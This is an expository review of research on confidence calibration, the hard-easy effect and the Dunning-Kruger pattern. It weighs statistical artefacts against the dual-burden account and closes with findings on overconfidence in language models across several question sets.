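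Random errors usually cancel out in an average, but errors in reported confidence can pull the average toward the middle of the scale. One cause is the scale's limited range (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000, *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*). On the usual scale from 50% to 100%, someone who feels certain can only err downward, and someone who is guessing can only err upward. People who get everything right cannot be overconfident, and people who get half right cannot be underconfident. If people picked numbers evenly across the scale without regard to the questions, their confidence would average 75% on every quiz. They would look overconfident when they got less than 75% right and underconfident when they got more. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence at about that accuracy.

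Juslin and colleagues compared a model based on random error with almost 40,000 answers collected in their laboratory. The model's predicted accuracy at each level of confidence was typically within about 3 percentage points of the observed accuracy. Random error is therefore enough to produce the curve, but other models could fit it too. The response-criteria account, for example, also predicts that confidence changes too little with difficulty.

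### Sensible guesses under uncertainty

Moore and Healy give a different reason why estimates move toward the middle. People who know their impressions are unreliable should rely on what they expected beforehand. Their model also explains why people rate themselves above others on easy tasks and below them on hard ones.

In the model, a person's quiz score depends on how easy the quiz is for everyone and on their own skill or luck that day. Afterwards they don't know the score, but they have a gut feeling about it that is right on average, with some error. A sensible person combines this feeling with their prior expectation, giving the feeling less weight the more error it contains. They have no direct impression of anyone else's score. Their own result is a clue to how easy the quiz was, but it also reflects their own skill or luck, so they should give it less weight when guessing how others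 did.

Suppose that people expect 5 out of 10 on a quiz of unknown difficulty. Let the variance be 4 for differences in difficulty between quizzes, 2 for differences between people on the same quiz, and 2 for error in the gut feeling. Of the total variance of 8 in gut feelings, 6 comes from real differences in a person's own score and 4 from the difficulty that everyone shares. The best estimates are therefore:

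own score = 5 + (6/8) × (gut feeling − 5)

another person's score = 5 + (4/8) × (gut feeling − 5)

People can misjudge their scores even when they make the best possible use of the information they have. On a hard quiz where people average 1 point, their gut feelings about their own scores also average 1. They estimate 2 points for themselves and 3 for someone else, so they overestimate their own score but think they did worse than others. On an easy quiz where the average is 9, they estimate 8 for themselves and 7 for someone else, so they underestimate their own score but think they did better than others.

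Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes. Before each quiz, the students predicted their scores without knowing how hard it would be, and expected 5.4 points on average. After answering, they estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant, and they earned money for accurate estimates.

| Quizzes | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Error in placing oneself relative to the other person |
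|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 0.48 points too high |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.04 points too high |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 1.36 points too low |

The students saw their own score and the other person's after every quiz, but their errors in estimating their own scores did not shrink steadily over the 18 rounds. Moore and Healy had expected this, because if people already make good use of imperfect information, feedback on old quizzes won't tell them much about how they did on a new one.

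Moore and Healy claim only that people's estimates fall between what they expected and what they experienced, not that people follow probability theory exactly. Their model also cannot explain overprecision. The students' ranges of likely scores should have contained the true score about 90% of the time, but did so only 73% of the time. Students who allowed properly for the error in their impressions would have given wider ranges.

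### Noise plus bias and the Dunning-Kruger pattern

In 2002 the psychologists Krueger and Mueller (Krueger is not the Kruger of the original studies) argued that regression to the mean and a general tendency to rate oneself highly would together produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern. Later researchers developed this argument into what they called the noise-plus-bias model, according to *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022).

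There is good evidence that people's self-estimates are only loosely related to their results and are biased upward. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022) cites a combined analysis of 41 studies in which people's estimates of their own intelligence correlated at 0.33 with their test results. Magnus and Peresetsky cite surveys in which 42% of engineers put their work in the top 5% among their peers and 94% of college professors rated themselves above average.

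The derivation needs one equation. Measure skill in standard deviations from the average person, so that 0 is average. Let the correlation between skill and self-estimate be 0.3, and let everyone, whatever their skill, rate themselves 0.5 standard deviations too high on average:

self-estimate = 0.5 + 0.3 × skill + random error

The random error averages zero at every level of skill, so nobody is worse than anyone else at judging themselves. If skill follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the least skilled quarter of people have an average skill of −1.27, and their self-estimates average 0.5 + 0.3 × (−1.27) = +0.12.

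| Group by skill | Average skill | Average self-estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −1.27 | +0.12 | about 1.4 too high |
| Second quarter | −0.32 | +0.40 | about 0.7 too high |
| Third quarter | +0.32 | +0.60 | about 0.3 too high |
| Top quarter | +1.27 | +0.88 | about 0.4 too low |

The lowest group overestimates itself most and the highest group underestimates itself, as in Kruger and Dunning's charts. Regression alone would make the errors at the two ends equal and opposite, but the bias raises every self-estimate by the same amount, which enlarges the error at the bottom and shrinks it at the top. The bottom quarter's self-estimate of +0.12 is about the 55th percentile, and the top quarter's +0.88 is about the 81st.

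The explanation needs the bias. Without it, people who knew nothing about their own skill would place themselves at the 50th percentile on average, and people who knew a little would place themselves on the correct side of it. Regression alone therefore cannot explain why Kruger and Dunning's lowest scorers put their test scores at the 62nd percentile.

The correlation of 0.3 also overstates how well people judged their own scores on some of Kruger and Dunning's tests. On the first logic test, the bottom quarter put their scores at the 62nd percentile and the top quarter at the 68th. The equation reproduces those figures only if the correlation is below 0.1. The groups had only about 11 students each, so chance may explain part of the low correlation. But if the correlation really was that low, students who had just finished a test knew almost nothing about where they stood, and the noise-plus-bias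 account doesn't explain why.

The account makes a testable prediction. If everyone judges themselves with the same amount of noise, self-estimates should scatter equally widely around the line relating them to skill, at every level of skill. If a lack of skill also reduces insight, the estimates should scatter more widely among the least skilled. In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed statistical tests for this difference in scatter and for whether the relationship is a straight line. Kruger and Dunning's comparison of four group averages cannot test either, because averaging removes the scatter.

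### The floor and ceiling of the scale

Magnus and Peresetsky argue that the limits of the scale are enough to produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern, without any general bias. A student who usually scores 95 out of 100 has much more room to guess too low than too high, and the reverse is true for a student who usually scores 5.

Magnus and Peresetsky collected data from 665 students at the International College of Economics and Finance in Moscow, who took a statistics exam in two parts. After the first part, students could predict their total mark out of 100, and 97% did. A prediction within 3 marks earned a bonus mark. The average mark was 39.8 and the average prediction 38.6, so on average the students did not overrate themselves. Magnus and Peresetsky then adjusted the predictions so that the average prediction in each year matched that year's average mark.

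In Magnus and Peresetsky's first model, a student's prediction is the mark they actually get plus a random error, and any prediction below 0 or above 100 moves to the nearest limit. They estimated that the errors had a standard deviation of 12.5 marks. Since students rarely predict exactly 0 or 100, the second model moves predictions that fall outside the scale to a random point inside it. This produced an S-shaped curve, with low scorers predicting marks that were too high and high scorers predicting marks that were too low. Magnus and Peresetsky concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect is "a statistical artifact".

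However, with errors of 12.5 marks, the limits in the first model affect only students near the ends of the scale. A student who gets 95 will predict about 92 on average, and a student who gets 80 will predict 79.7. In the second model the effect is larger at the ends but still small in the middle. To match the data closely across the whole range, Magnus and Peresetsky had to raise the standard deviation of the errors to about 30 marks, although the actual gaps between predictions and marks had a standard deviation of 13. Limits on the scale are therefore part of the explanation, but probably not all of it, even for their own students.

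Another likely cause is that the students made their predictions before seeing the second half of the exam. A student who then met a topic they had not revised got a lower mark than they could have foreseen, and so was counted as a low scorer who had predicted too high a mark. This problem comes from using the same mark both to sort the students and to measure their errors.

### Using one score twice

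Double-dipping means using one test score both to sort people by skill and to measure how far off their self-estimates are. Luck in the score then affects both steps. Bad luck, for example, moves a person into the low-scoring group and also makes their self-estimate look too high.

The effect appears even when people know their own skill exactly. Suppose they do, and that 80% of the variance in test scores comes from skill and the rest from luck. The quarter with the lowest scores averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, but its members' skill averages 0.8 × 1.27 = 1.02 below. They report their skill correctly, yet appear to overestimate themselves by 0.25 standard deviations. That is less than a fifth of the error in the bottom quarter of the noise-plus-bias example, so luck in a reasonably reliable test cannot account for most of the pattern. A researcher can remove the error caused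 by luck by sorting people on one test and measuring their error on another.

The same fault affects the hard-easy effect, because researchers plot overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy, against accuracy. Juslin and colleagues call the problem linear dependency. In their example, four groups each have a true accuracy of 75% and an average confidence of 75%, so none is overconfident. By chance, two of the groups score 80% on the test and two score 70%. The first two look underconfident by 5 points and the others overconfident by 5, which gives a perfect negative correlation between accuracy and overconfidence even though there is no hard-easy effect.

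Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, showed how general this is. Across a series of tests, the relationship between accuracy and overconfidence is:

covariance(accuracy, overconfidence) = covariance(accuracy, confidence) − variance(accuracy)

A hard-easy effect always appears if average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Accuracy varies by chance even when the tests are equally hard, because each answer is either right or wrong. If a person is 75% sure of every answer on a 20-question test and has exactly a 75% chance of getting each one right, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Their confidence stays at 75%, so they look overconfident by 10 points when they score 65% and underconfident by 10 points when they score 85%.

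Merkle then asked how much random error in reported confidence would make the hard-easy effect disappear. With true probabilities spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the variance of the error would have to be at least 0.167, but earlier researchers had estimated it at between 0.015 and 0.03. He concluded that both perfect and awful judges will show a hard-easy effect in almost all realistic experiments, so finding the effect doesn't help psychologists choose between theories.

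This conclusion is sound for tests that differ by luck, but chance matters less as tests get longer. With 200 questions, the standard deviation in the example falls from 10 points to 3. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 experiment also classed questions as easy or hard before anyone answered them, so it did not use the same answers to sort the questions and to score them. People's confidence still changed much too little between the easy and hard halves. Noisy judgements can explain that result, as can confidence criteria that people barely moved, but chance in the scores cannot.

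### What the statistical arguments leave unexplained

None of these arguments makes the overestimation disappear. In the noise-plus-bias example, the least skilled quarter still place themselves slightly above average. Someone in that group who relies on their own judgement to decide whether to study more or ask for help will make the same mistake whether the cause is a dual burden or noise and bias. Double-dipping is a partial exception, because the error that comes from luck in the scoring is in the measurement, not in the person's view of their skill.

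Noise is also a shortcoming of self-knowledge. If skill and self-estimate have a correlation of 0.3, the person with the higher self-estimate is the more skilled of two people only about 60% of the time. A uniform bias does less harm. If everyone rated themselves 0.5 standard deviations too high with no random error, their self-estimates would still rank them perfectly, and anyone who knew the size of the bias could subtract it. For the same reason, inflated confidence in single answers does less harm than noisy confidence.

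Harvey objected that people who explain overconfidence as a regression effect seem to mean something quite different by the word from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. Psychologists such as Koriat and colleagues wanted to know what goes on in someone's mind when they are too sure of an answer. A regression argument concerns the averages of many judgements, and it is compatible with many kinds of thinking, including the neglect of contrary evidence.

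The statistical arguments therefore remove one piece of evidence for the dual-burden account without showing that the account is false. Kruger and Dunning also found that the weakest students graded other people's grammar tests badly, which regression to the mean does not explain. If the least skilled also have noisier views of their own work, both explanations are partly right, but four group averages cannot show whether they do.

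## Experiments that separate poor self-insight from noise

Kruger and Dunning attributed their low scorers' inflated self-estimates to a dual burden, in which people who lack a skill also lack the ability to notice their mistakes. But noisy self-estimates with a general upward bias produce the same charts. To separate these explanations, a researcher can measure skill on one set of questions and errors in self-estimation on another, so that bad luck on one test doesn't both lower measured skill and exaggerate overestimation. Asking for confidence after every answer helps more, because it shows whether low scorers trust their wrong answers less than their right ones. For the hard-easy effect, the researcher also has to draw questions at random from a defined class, so that the hard questions are not simply the tricky ones.

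### The hard-easy effect after corrections

Gigerenzer and colleagues nearly removed overconfidence in their experiments by sampling questions at random. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the random questions were easier. They asked people to compare American states and found overconfidence on population (68% correct), voting rates (51%) and education levels (49%). Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell also ran experiments for *The Hard-Easy Effect in Subjective Probability Calibration* (1996), and concluded that the effect arises because people barely move their response criteria, rather than because of how questions are selected.

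Juslin and colleagues pooled the data available in 1998 on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People answered selected questions in 95 samples and questions drawn at random from a defined class in 35. Average confidence was 73% for both types. People got 64% of the selected questions and 72% of the random ones right, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points and 1 percentage point respectively.

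Difficulty explained only part of this gap. When Juslin and colleagues compared hard samples of equal difficulty, on which people got 65% right, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 points for random ones. Selection therefore exaggerates people's overconfidence on hard questions but doesn't account for all of it.

They then took 17 random samples from their own laboratory and corrected for two faults. To stop the same answers from counting twice, they split each sample in half, measured difficulty on one half and overconfidence on the other, and then swapped the halves. To correct for the limits of the confidence scale, they estimated the random error in people's reported numbers and subtracted the hard-easy effect that this error alone would create.

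| Data | Change in overconfidence when accuracy rises by 10 points |
|---|---|
| 95 samples of selected questions | −7.2 points |
| 35 samples of random questions | −5.3 points |
| 17 random samples from their own laboratory | −6.3 points |
| The same 17, corrected for the limits of the scale | −4.1 points |
| The same 17, corrected for double-dipping | −4.2 points |
| The same 17, with both corrections | −2.0 points |

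The figure would be −10 for people who ignored difficulty and 0 for people who followed it perfectly. After both corrections, Juslin and colleagues would expect people to be overconfident by only 3 points on questions where they got half right. They concluded that the hard-easy effect had nearly disappeared, and with it the main support for the response-criteria account. But the last figure has a margin of error of ±2.7 points, so the true value could be zero or almost as large as the uncorrected −5.3. Juslin and colleagues also warned that each correction rests on assumptions and that the errors could add up.

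The correction for the limits of the scale is more doubtful than the correction for double-dipping. Merkle reports that a model of random error can imitate data from the response-criteria model and from models in which people neglect the case against their answer. An estimate of "random" error therefore probably includes some of the psychological bias that researchers are trying to find, and subtracting it removes that bias too. Anyone who relies on a reported number is affected by the error too, so for practical purposes the correction removes something real. The correction for double-dipping removes a true artefact, and on its own it left two-thirds of the effect in place. Two-thirds may be slightly too low, because half a sample gives a noisier measure of difficulty, which pulls the result toward zero.

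Merkle argues that almost any judge will show a hard-easy effect. If so, Suantak and colleagues could not support the response-criteria explanation just by finding the effect. Merkle's argument also weakens the counterexamples that Gigerenzer and colleagues cited, in which people were less overconfident on the harder of two tasks, because he defines the effect as a trend across many tests and two are too few to establish or refute a trend. Merkle suggests studying other features of people's answers, such as how often they use each number on the confidence scale.

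### Harder tasks and better measures of skill

Unlike the dual-burden account, the noise-plus-bias account predicts that the direction of the bias determines which group looks worst at self-assessment. Moore and Healy found that people tend to place themselves above others on easy tasks and below them on hard ones. In the earlier example, everyone rated themselves 0.5 standard deviations too high, and the bottom quarter made the larger error. If everyone instead rates themselves 0.5 too low, the top quarter makes the larger error, underestimating itself by 1.4 while the bottom quarter overestimates itself by 0.4.

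Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006), in *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It*, tested this by varying task difficulty. On difficult tasks, the best performers misjudged their rank more than the worst performers did, which is evidence against the idea that the unskilled are always the worst judges of themselves. But it doesn't show that low scorers have good insight. When a task is so hard that most people guess they did badly, those who did badly can be right without knowing anything about their own work.

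In *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008), Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, looked for the pattern in more realistic settings and corrected for unreliable tests. To see how such a correction works, suppose that self-estimates rise by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of test score, and that skill accounts for 80% of the variance in scores. Luck in the scores has weakened the relationship, so the researcher divides 0.3 by 0.8 and gets 0.375. Perfect insight would give 1, so most of the pattern remains. It would vanish only if skill accounted for as little as 30% of the variance in scores.

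After correcting for noise in the test, Ehrlinger and colleagues found a weaker but still robust pattern. They also paid people for accurate estimates, but the estimates did not become more accurate. That counts against the idea that low scorers know how they did and simply want to look good. Neither result separates the dual burden from noise, because the correction leaves the noise in people's estimates, and payment can't give people information they don't have.

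Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, asked economics students to estimate their performance on a course exam and grouped them by their grades in earlier courses, so bad luck on the exam could not put a student in the low-skill group. According to Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, the pattern was somewhat weaker but "survived quite well". Earlier grades are an imperfect guide to skill on a particular exam, so each group mixes strong and weak students. Part of the weakening may come from this mixing rather than from removing luck.

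### Modelling how people estimate their own scores

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, wrote the two accounts as versions of one mathematical model and asked which version better fitted people's estimates of their scores. The model has three steps:

1. Before the test, a person has a belief about their ability, with some uncertainty around it.
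2. After each question, they form a view of whether they got it right. This view is wrong with probability ε (epsilon). At ε = 0 they always know, and at ε = 0.5 their view is no better than a coin toss.
3. They combine these views with their earlier belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, and turn the result into an estimated score.

In the simpler version, ε is the same for everyone. Low scorers still overestimate themselves, as in Moore and Healy's model, because they lean on what they expected beforehand. In the other version, ε depends on how well the person did:

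ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions right)

With a positive α, low scorers misjudge more of their answers. This is the dual-burden account in mathematical form.

The two versions differ mostly at the very lowest and highest scores, where small experiments have almost no participants. Jansen and colleagues calculated from pilot data that even a study of 4,000 people would favour the dual-burden version only 82% to 85% of the time. They therefore recruited nearly 4,000 people online for each of two tests, one with 20 grammar questions and the other with 20 logic questions, all from Kruger and Dunning's materials. After excluding people who failed attention checks, rushed or took part twice, they had 3,515 people for grammar and 3,543 for logic.

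| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average estimate | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Simpler version: share of own answers misjudged | 40% | 45% |
| Dual-burden version: share misjudged by someone with no right answers | 45% | 50% |
| Dual-burden version: share misjudged by someone with all answers right | 35% | 35% |
| Reduction in squared error from using the dual-burden version | 1.0% | 1.6% |

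Statistical tests strongly favoured the dual-burden version on both sets of questions, but letting ε vary improved the fit by less than 2%. With thousands of participants, a test can detect a very small difference. The fitted values also imply that even the best performers misjudge about a third of their answers, so poor insight is widespread and low scorers are only somewhat worse. Jansen and colleagues caution against reading much into any single parameter, because a firmer belief before the test would have a similar effect to a larger ε.

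Jansen and colleagues measured each person's skill from the same 20 answers whose score that person had to estimate, so luck could affect the results at the bottom of the range. Each question had five options, so someone who guessed throughout would get four right on average. Whether they got two or six would be chance, and insight couldn't tell them which. Estimates would hardly change with score among such people, and the dual-burden version fits that kind of flattening better. Jansen and colleagues also asked people to estimate only their total, so they inferred the share of misjudged answers from the model rather than observing it.

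### The exchange in *The Psychologist*

In March 2022, Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala argued in *The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, that statistical artefacts shape the Dunning-Kruger pattern so strongly that it is not evidence for the dual burden. Dunning replied the same month, and they answered him.

Dunning mainly complained that they had left out the research that answers their objections. Feld's group had avoided double-dipping, Ehrlinger's had corrected for unreliable tests, and Jansen's had found that a model in which low scorers have poorer insight fitted best. Dunning also cited evidence that does not depend on comparing estimated and actual scores. In a class of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 36 failed, but only three of them realised it before watching a video of themselves, and only 17 afterwards. In a survey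 of 1,300 Americans, about a third claimed to know as much about the causes of autism as doctors and scientists, and this group knew the least.

Dunning's strongest example concerns people who follow a wrong rule. An investment of £100 at 5% interest, compounded every year, grows to £265 after 20 years. Many people confidently answer £200 because they add £5 a year, while people with no theory of how interest works are more aware that they don't know. Dunning and colleagues reported in 2013 that the Dunning-Kruger pattern is strongest where people have systematic misconceptions of this kind, and he argued that a statistical artefact would not depend on what people believe about the task.

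Dunning also argued that the pattern is real and that "the quarrel is merely over what produces it". Among more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics and gynaecology rotation, those who got a D+ or lower on the final exam had expected a B− on average. Their overconfidence could affect patients even if it came from noise.

McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, replied that they had never denied the pattern. They accused Dunning of switching between two meanings of the effect, the pattern and his explanation of it. They pointed out that avoiding double-dipping weakens the pattern, and that regression to the mean would also be expected to produce what remains. Height and weight show the same regression, even when both are measured exactly. McIntosh and Della Sala considered the work by Jansen and colleagues promising, but noted that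 the two versions of the model were indistinguishable when plotted by quarters of the sample.

They dismissed some of Dunning's other evidence as circular. If a knowledge test includes myths about autism, comparing belief in those myths with test scores measures the same thing twice. They did not address the resuscitation class, which is harder to dismiss. Even so, we can't conclude much from the number who recognised their failure unless we know how many of the students who passed thought they had failed. If nearly everyone assumed they had passed, a general bias would explain the result before the video. The 19 students who watched themselves fail and still did not see it are better evidence that a lack of knowledge keeps people from noticing their mistakes.

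The two sides ended up closer than their tone suggests. McIntosh and Della Sala agreed that people who apply a wrong rule can be overconfident for psychological reasons. They also expected that proper methods would often show that the poorest performers were the least able to tell their successes from their failures, but said this would not make them overconfident or deluded. They were already collecting data that could test this expectation.

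### Confidence in each answer

*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment published as a Registered Report, which means reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected the data. The 151 participants were students or graduates, mostly from the University of Edinburgh. Each puzzle showed a grid of shapes with one missing, and participants chose which of two shapes completed it. The grid disappeared after 17 seconds.

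The first 48 puzzles measured skill. On the next 90, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). Finally, they estimated how they would rank among 100 Edinburgh students and where their score fell on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 100 for a perfect result. Skill on the first 48 puzzles correlated at 0.75 with performance on the next 90, so the puzzles measured a fairly stable ability.

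The Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared even though skill was measured on separate puzzles. Less skilled people overestimated themselves more. The rank correlation (ρ) between skill and the error in self-estimates was −0.57 for estimates of rank and −0.43 for estimates of score.

To see whether poor insight caused this, McIntosh and colleagues measured how well each person's confidence separated their right and wrong answers. They started with d′ ("d-prime"), the usual measure of how well someone can tell two options apart. A d′ of 0 means guessing, 1 corresponds to about 69% right, and 2 to about 84%. They then calculated meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence ratings. Someone with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1 gets about 84% of the puzzles right, but their confidence separates their right and wrong answers only as well as that of an ideal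 judge who gets about 69% right.

Meta-d′ measures metacognitive sensitivity. Dividing it by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency, which is how much of the information behind a person's answers is also reflected in their confidence. Even an ideal judge who knows little about a puzzle will have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, so poor performers will almost inevitably have low sensitivity. If the dual-burden account is right and poor performers are also bad at monitoring themselves, given what they know, their efficiency should be low too.

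| Measure | Correlation with d′ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Metacognitive efficiency | −0.13 | −0.29 to 0.05 |
| Average confidence, with right and wrong answers weighted equally | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.45 |

Poor performers were less able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, as the dual-burden account predicts. But there was no sign that they made worse use of the information they had, and they were less confident than good performers. Everyone's average confidence was below 2.5 on the puzzles they got wrong, but good performers were much more confident on the puzzles they got right.

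It is harder to say whether the poorest performers were overconfident. Their average rating was about 2.3, though one might expect ratings close to 1 because they did little better than chance. McIntosh and colleagues point out that the best performers gave about the same rating on puzzles they got wrong, so 2.3 may be how people express real uncertainty on this scale. That is plausible, but a rating from 1 to 4 is not a probability, so it can't be compared directly with the percentage of right answers. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about discrimination than about overconfidence.

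McIntosh and colleagues used path analysis, which estimates how much of the relationship between two variables runs through each of several others. For estimates of rank, the total relationship between skill and error was −0.54. Of this, −0.69 ran through performance on the 90 puzzles and +0.15 through the three measures of metacognition, so the metacognitive differences slightly reduced the Dunning-Kruger pattern. The evidence is weaker for estimates of score. In the full model they had planned in advance, no single path was statistically significant, and the metacognitive path was −0.12, in the direction of the dual-burden account. It became +0.15 only after they dropped two of the measures.

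McIntosh and colleagues also compared these models with simpler ones that included only performance, and the simpler models did far better on the usual statistic for such comparisons. This adds little, because the statistic can only compare models of the same data, and the size of the gap suggests that the simpler models left out some of the measures. They describe this comparison as exploratory, and their main result doesn't depend on it.

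A defender of the dual-burden account could better object that the error in a self-estimate is the estimate minus the performance, so performance is bound to have a strong path to the error. That leaves open why people's estimates followed their performance so loosely, with correlations of only 0.43 for rank and 0.47 for score. McIntosh and colleagues showed that the ability to judge single answers does not explain this, at least not in a way that makes the least skilled look worst, but they didn't show what does. Still, their experiment is the strongest test of the account so far, because it removed luck from the measure of skill and directly measured the ability that the account is about.

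In an earlier experiment by the same group, people pointed at a dot or recalled where it had been. Less skilled people again had poorer insight, but this made only a small and statistically insignificant contribution to the pattern. McIntosh and colleagues suspect that the pattern will appear in any task where it is hard for people to know their score.

### Tasks that invite confident mistakes

McIntosh and colleagues accept that on some tasks people consistently apply a mistaken rule and so give wrong answers with high confidence. Completing a grid of unfamiliar shapes is different, because people don't come to it with a mistaken rule already in mind.

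One question of the type used in the Cognitive Reflection Test asks what place you are in if you are running a race and pass the person in second place. The answer that comes to mind is first, but the right answer is second. Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, gave seven such questions to 169 female students in Abu Dhabi and asked them how many they had got right. The researchers counted intuitive errors, such as "first", separately from other errors. Among low scorers, both kinds of error predicted overestimation, but intuitive errors predicted it more strongly. Neither kind predicted it among high scorers. This fits the idea that people trust an answer because it came easily, and that low scorers do this more.

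The test is an extreme case of the item selection that Gigerenzer and colleagues criticised, since its questions were chosen for having an obvious answer that is wrong. It was also unreliable in this experiment. Its internal consistency, a measure of how far the questions agree with one another, was 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect. At that level, a student who scored one standard deviation below average would typically be only about a third of a standard deviation below average in ability. Sorting students by this score and also measuring their errors against it would by itself create much of the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

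*The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a conference poster by Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), reports more direct evidence for the dual burden. In the study, 383 undergraduates took a 20-question English test and judged each answer as well as their total score. Low performers were highly confident in both their right and their wrong answers. Poor performers in the puzzle experiment also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, but their confidence was modest. The difference may arise because students bring mistaken rules to a language test, so a wrong answer can feel as familiar as a right one. That would support Kruger and Dunning's explanation on the kind of test they began with. But a poster goes through less scrutiny than a Registered Report, and even an ideal judge with little knowledge would discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers. The high confidence in wrong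 answers is the finding that most needs replication.

### Newer tests with mixed results

Other researchers have used two statistical tests that Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed in 2020. One tests whether self-estimates scatter more widely among less skilled people, and the other tests whether self-estimates rise more steeply with skill among more skilled people. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) applied both to creative thinking. In two studies, with 425 and 317 people, participants invented uses for everyday objects such as a brick, and independent raters scored the ideas. Participants estimated their creativity before and after the task, both in general and compared with others.

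Lebuda and colleagues found the Dunning-Kruger pattern in every condition when they sorted people into quarters, as Kruger and Dunning had, but the newer tests did not consistently find it. Participants tended to place themselves slightly below others, so the pattern didn't depend on a general tendency to rate oneself above average. Lebuda and colleagues report that earlier work on intelligence and financial literacy had a similar outcome, and that the test for a changing slope gave only tentative support, on verbal intelligence.

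Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, reached a different result with nationally representative data on British children. They measured ability with 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, and self-assessed ability with what the children said at ages 10 and 16 about their schoolwork and how clever they were. They repeated analyses by Gignac and Zajenkowski and by another group, and found that self-assessments matched ability more closely among people with higher ability. Men tended to overestimate themselves and women to underestimate themselves, but the Dunning-Kruger effect did not differ by gender.

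Luck matters much less over eighteen tests than on one, which is an advantage over most earlier work. The self-assessments are less convincing. How clever children think they are is not an estimate of any particular score, and they may compare themselves with their classmates rather than with the whole country. A child in the bottom third nationally could then be right to feel about average at school, which would weaken the link between ability and self-assessment even if children had good insight.

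*They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much* (Hall and Smith, 2026) tested whether telling students how much they knew about politics would reduce their overconfidence. Over 11 semesters of an introductory political science course for undergraduates, this feedback made no consistent difference, mainly because the students showed little of the overconfidence that the Dunning-Kruger effect predicts. Hall and Smith suggest that earlier findings of the effect in political knowledge, which was supposed to be a classic case, may have been exaggerated or may have come from how researchers measured overconfidence. Students who choose a politics course are not typical citizens, so the result is better evidence that the effect is not universal than that it is absent from the public.

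### What is settled about people and what is not

Both sides accept that low scorers often overestimate themselves the most, and that this pattern shrinks but doesn't disappear when researchers measure skill separately. They also accept that people in general are poor at estimating their total scores. Most of the Dunning-Kruger pattern can therefore be explained without assuming that unskilled people are unusually bad at judging themselves. The popular claim that incompetent people are especially sure of themselves has little support as a general rule.

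It is also fairly clear that people who are worse at a task are worse at telling which of their answers are right. The puzzle experiment showed this with good methods, and it is what one would expect of people with less information. Researchers disagree about whether these people are also worse at using the information they have. McIntosh and colleagues found no sign of this, but they tested only puzzles. Jansen and colleagues found a small effect on grammar and logic, but they didn't ask about single answers. An experiment with the original grammar and logic questions, confidence ratings for every answer and a separate measure of skill would be a much better test than another chart that groups people into quarters by score.

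Compound interest and the race question show that people who lack the relevant knowledge can follow a mistaken rule and feel sure of the wrong answer. Researchers have not established how often this happens. If it is common in ordinary work, the dual-burden account matters in practice even if it explains little of the average pattern.

In the hard-easy effect, people's reported confidence changes too little with difficulty, and neither item selection nor double-dipping fully explains this. Random error and fixed response criteria could both still be causes, and measuring the effect more precisely will not distinguish between them.

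## The view that language models repeat the human patterns

Researchers who test language models can avoid some of the problems that divided the psychologists. A model can answer thousands of questions, so luck has little effect on its score, and researchers can give every model the same questions. Since 2025, several groups have used these advantages to test for the hard-easy effect and the Dunning-Kruger pattern in models. The evidence for the hard-easy effect is good, although models differ widely in how strongly they show it. The evidence for the Dunning-Kruger pattern is more mixed, because some of the published figures cannot be right and others do not measure overconfidence.

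### Eleven models on six sets of questions

The best evidence comes from Michael and colleagues, who registered their analysis plan in advance. They tested five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six ordinary chat models. For each multiple-choice question, the model wrote a short explanation and gave a probability for every option. Its confidence was the probability it gave its chosen option.

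The overall figures of 88% confidence and 79% accuracy combine sets of questions with very different results. Each row of this table averages the published results of the eleven models.

| Question set | Task | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions with four options | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
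| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles with five options | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| LifeEval | Guessing someone's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 points |
| HaluEval | Rating a ready-made answer | 52% | 69% | +17 points |

Weighted by the number of questions in each set, these figures average about 81% confidence and about 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the headline figures, but the gap is still 9 points.

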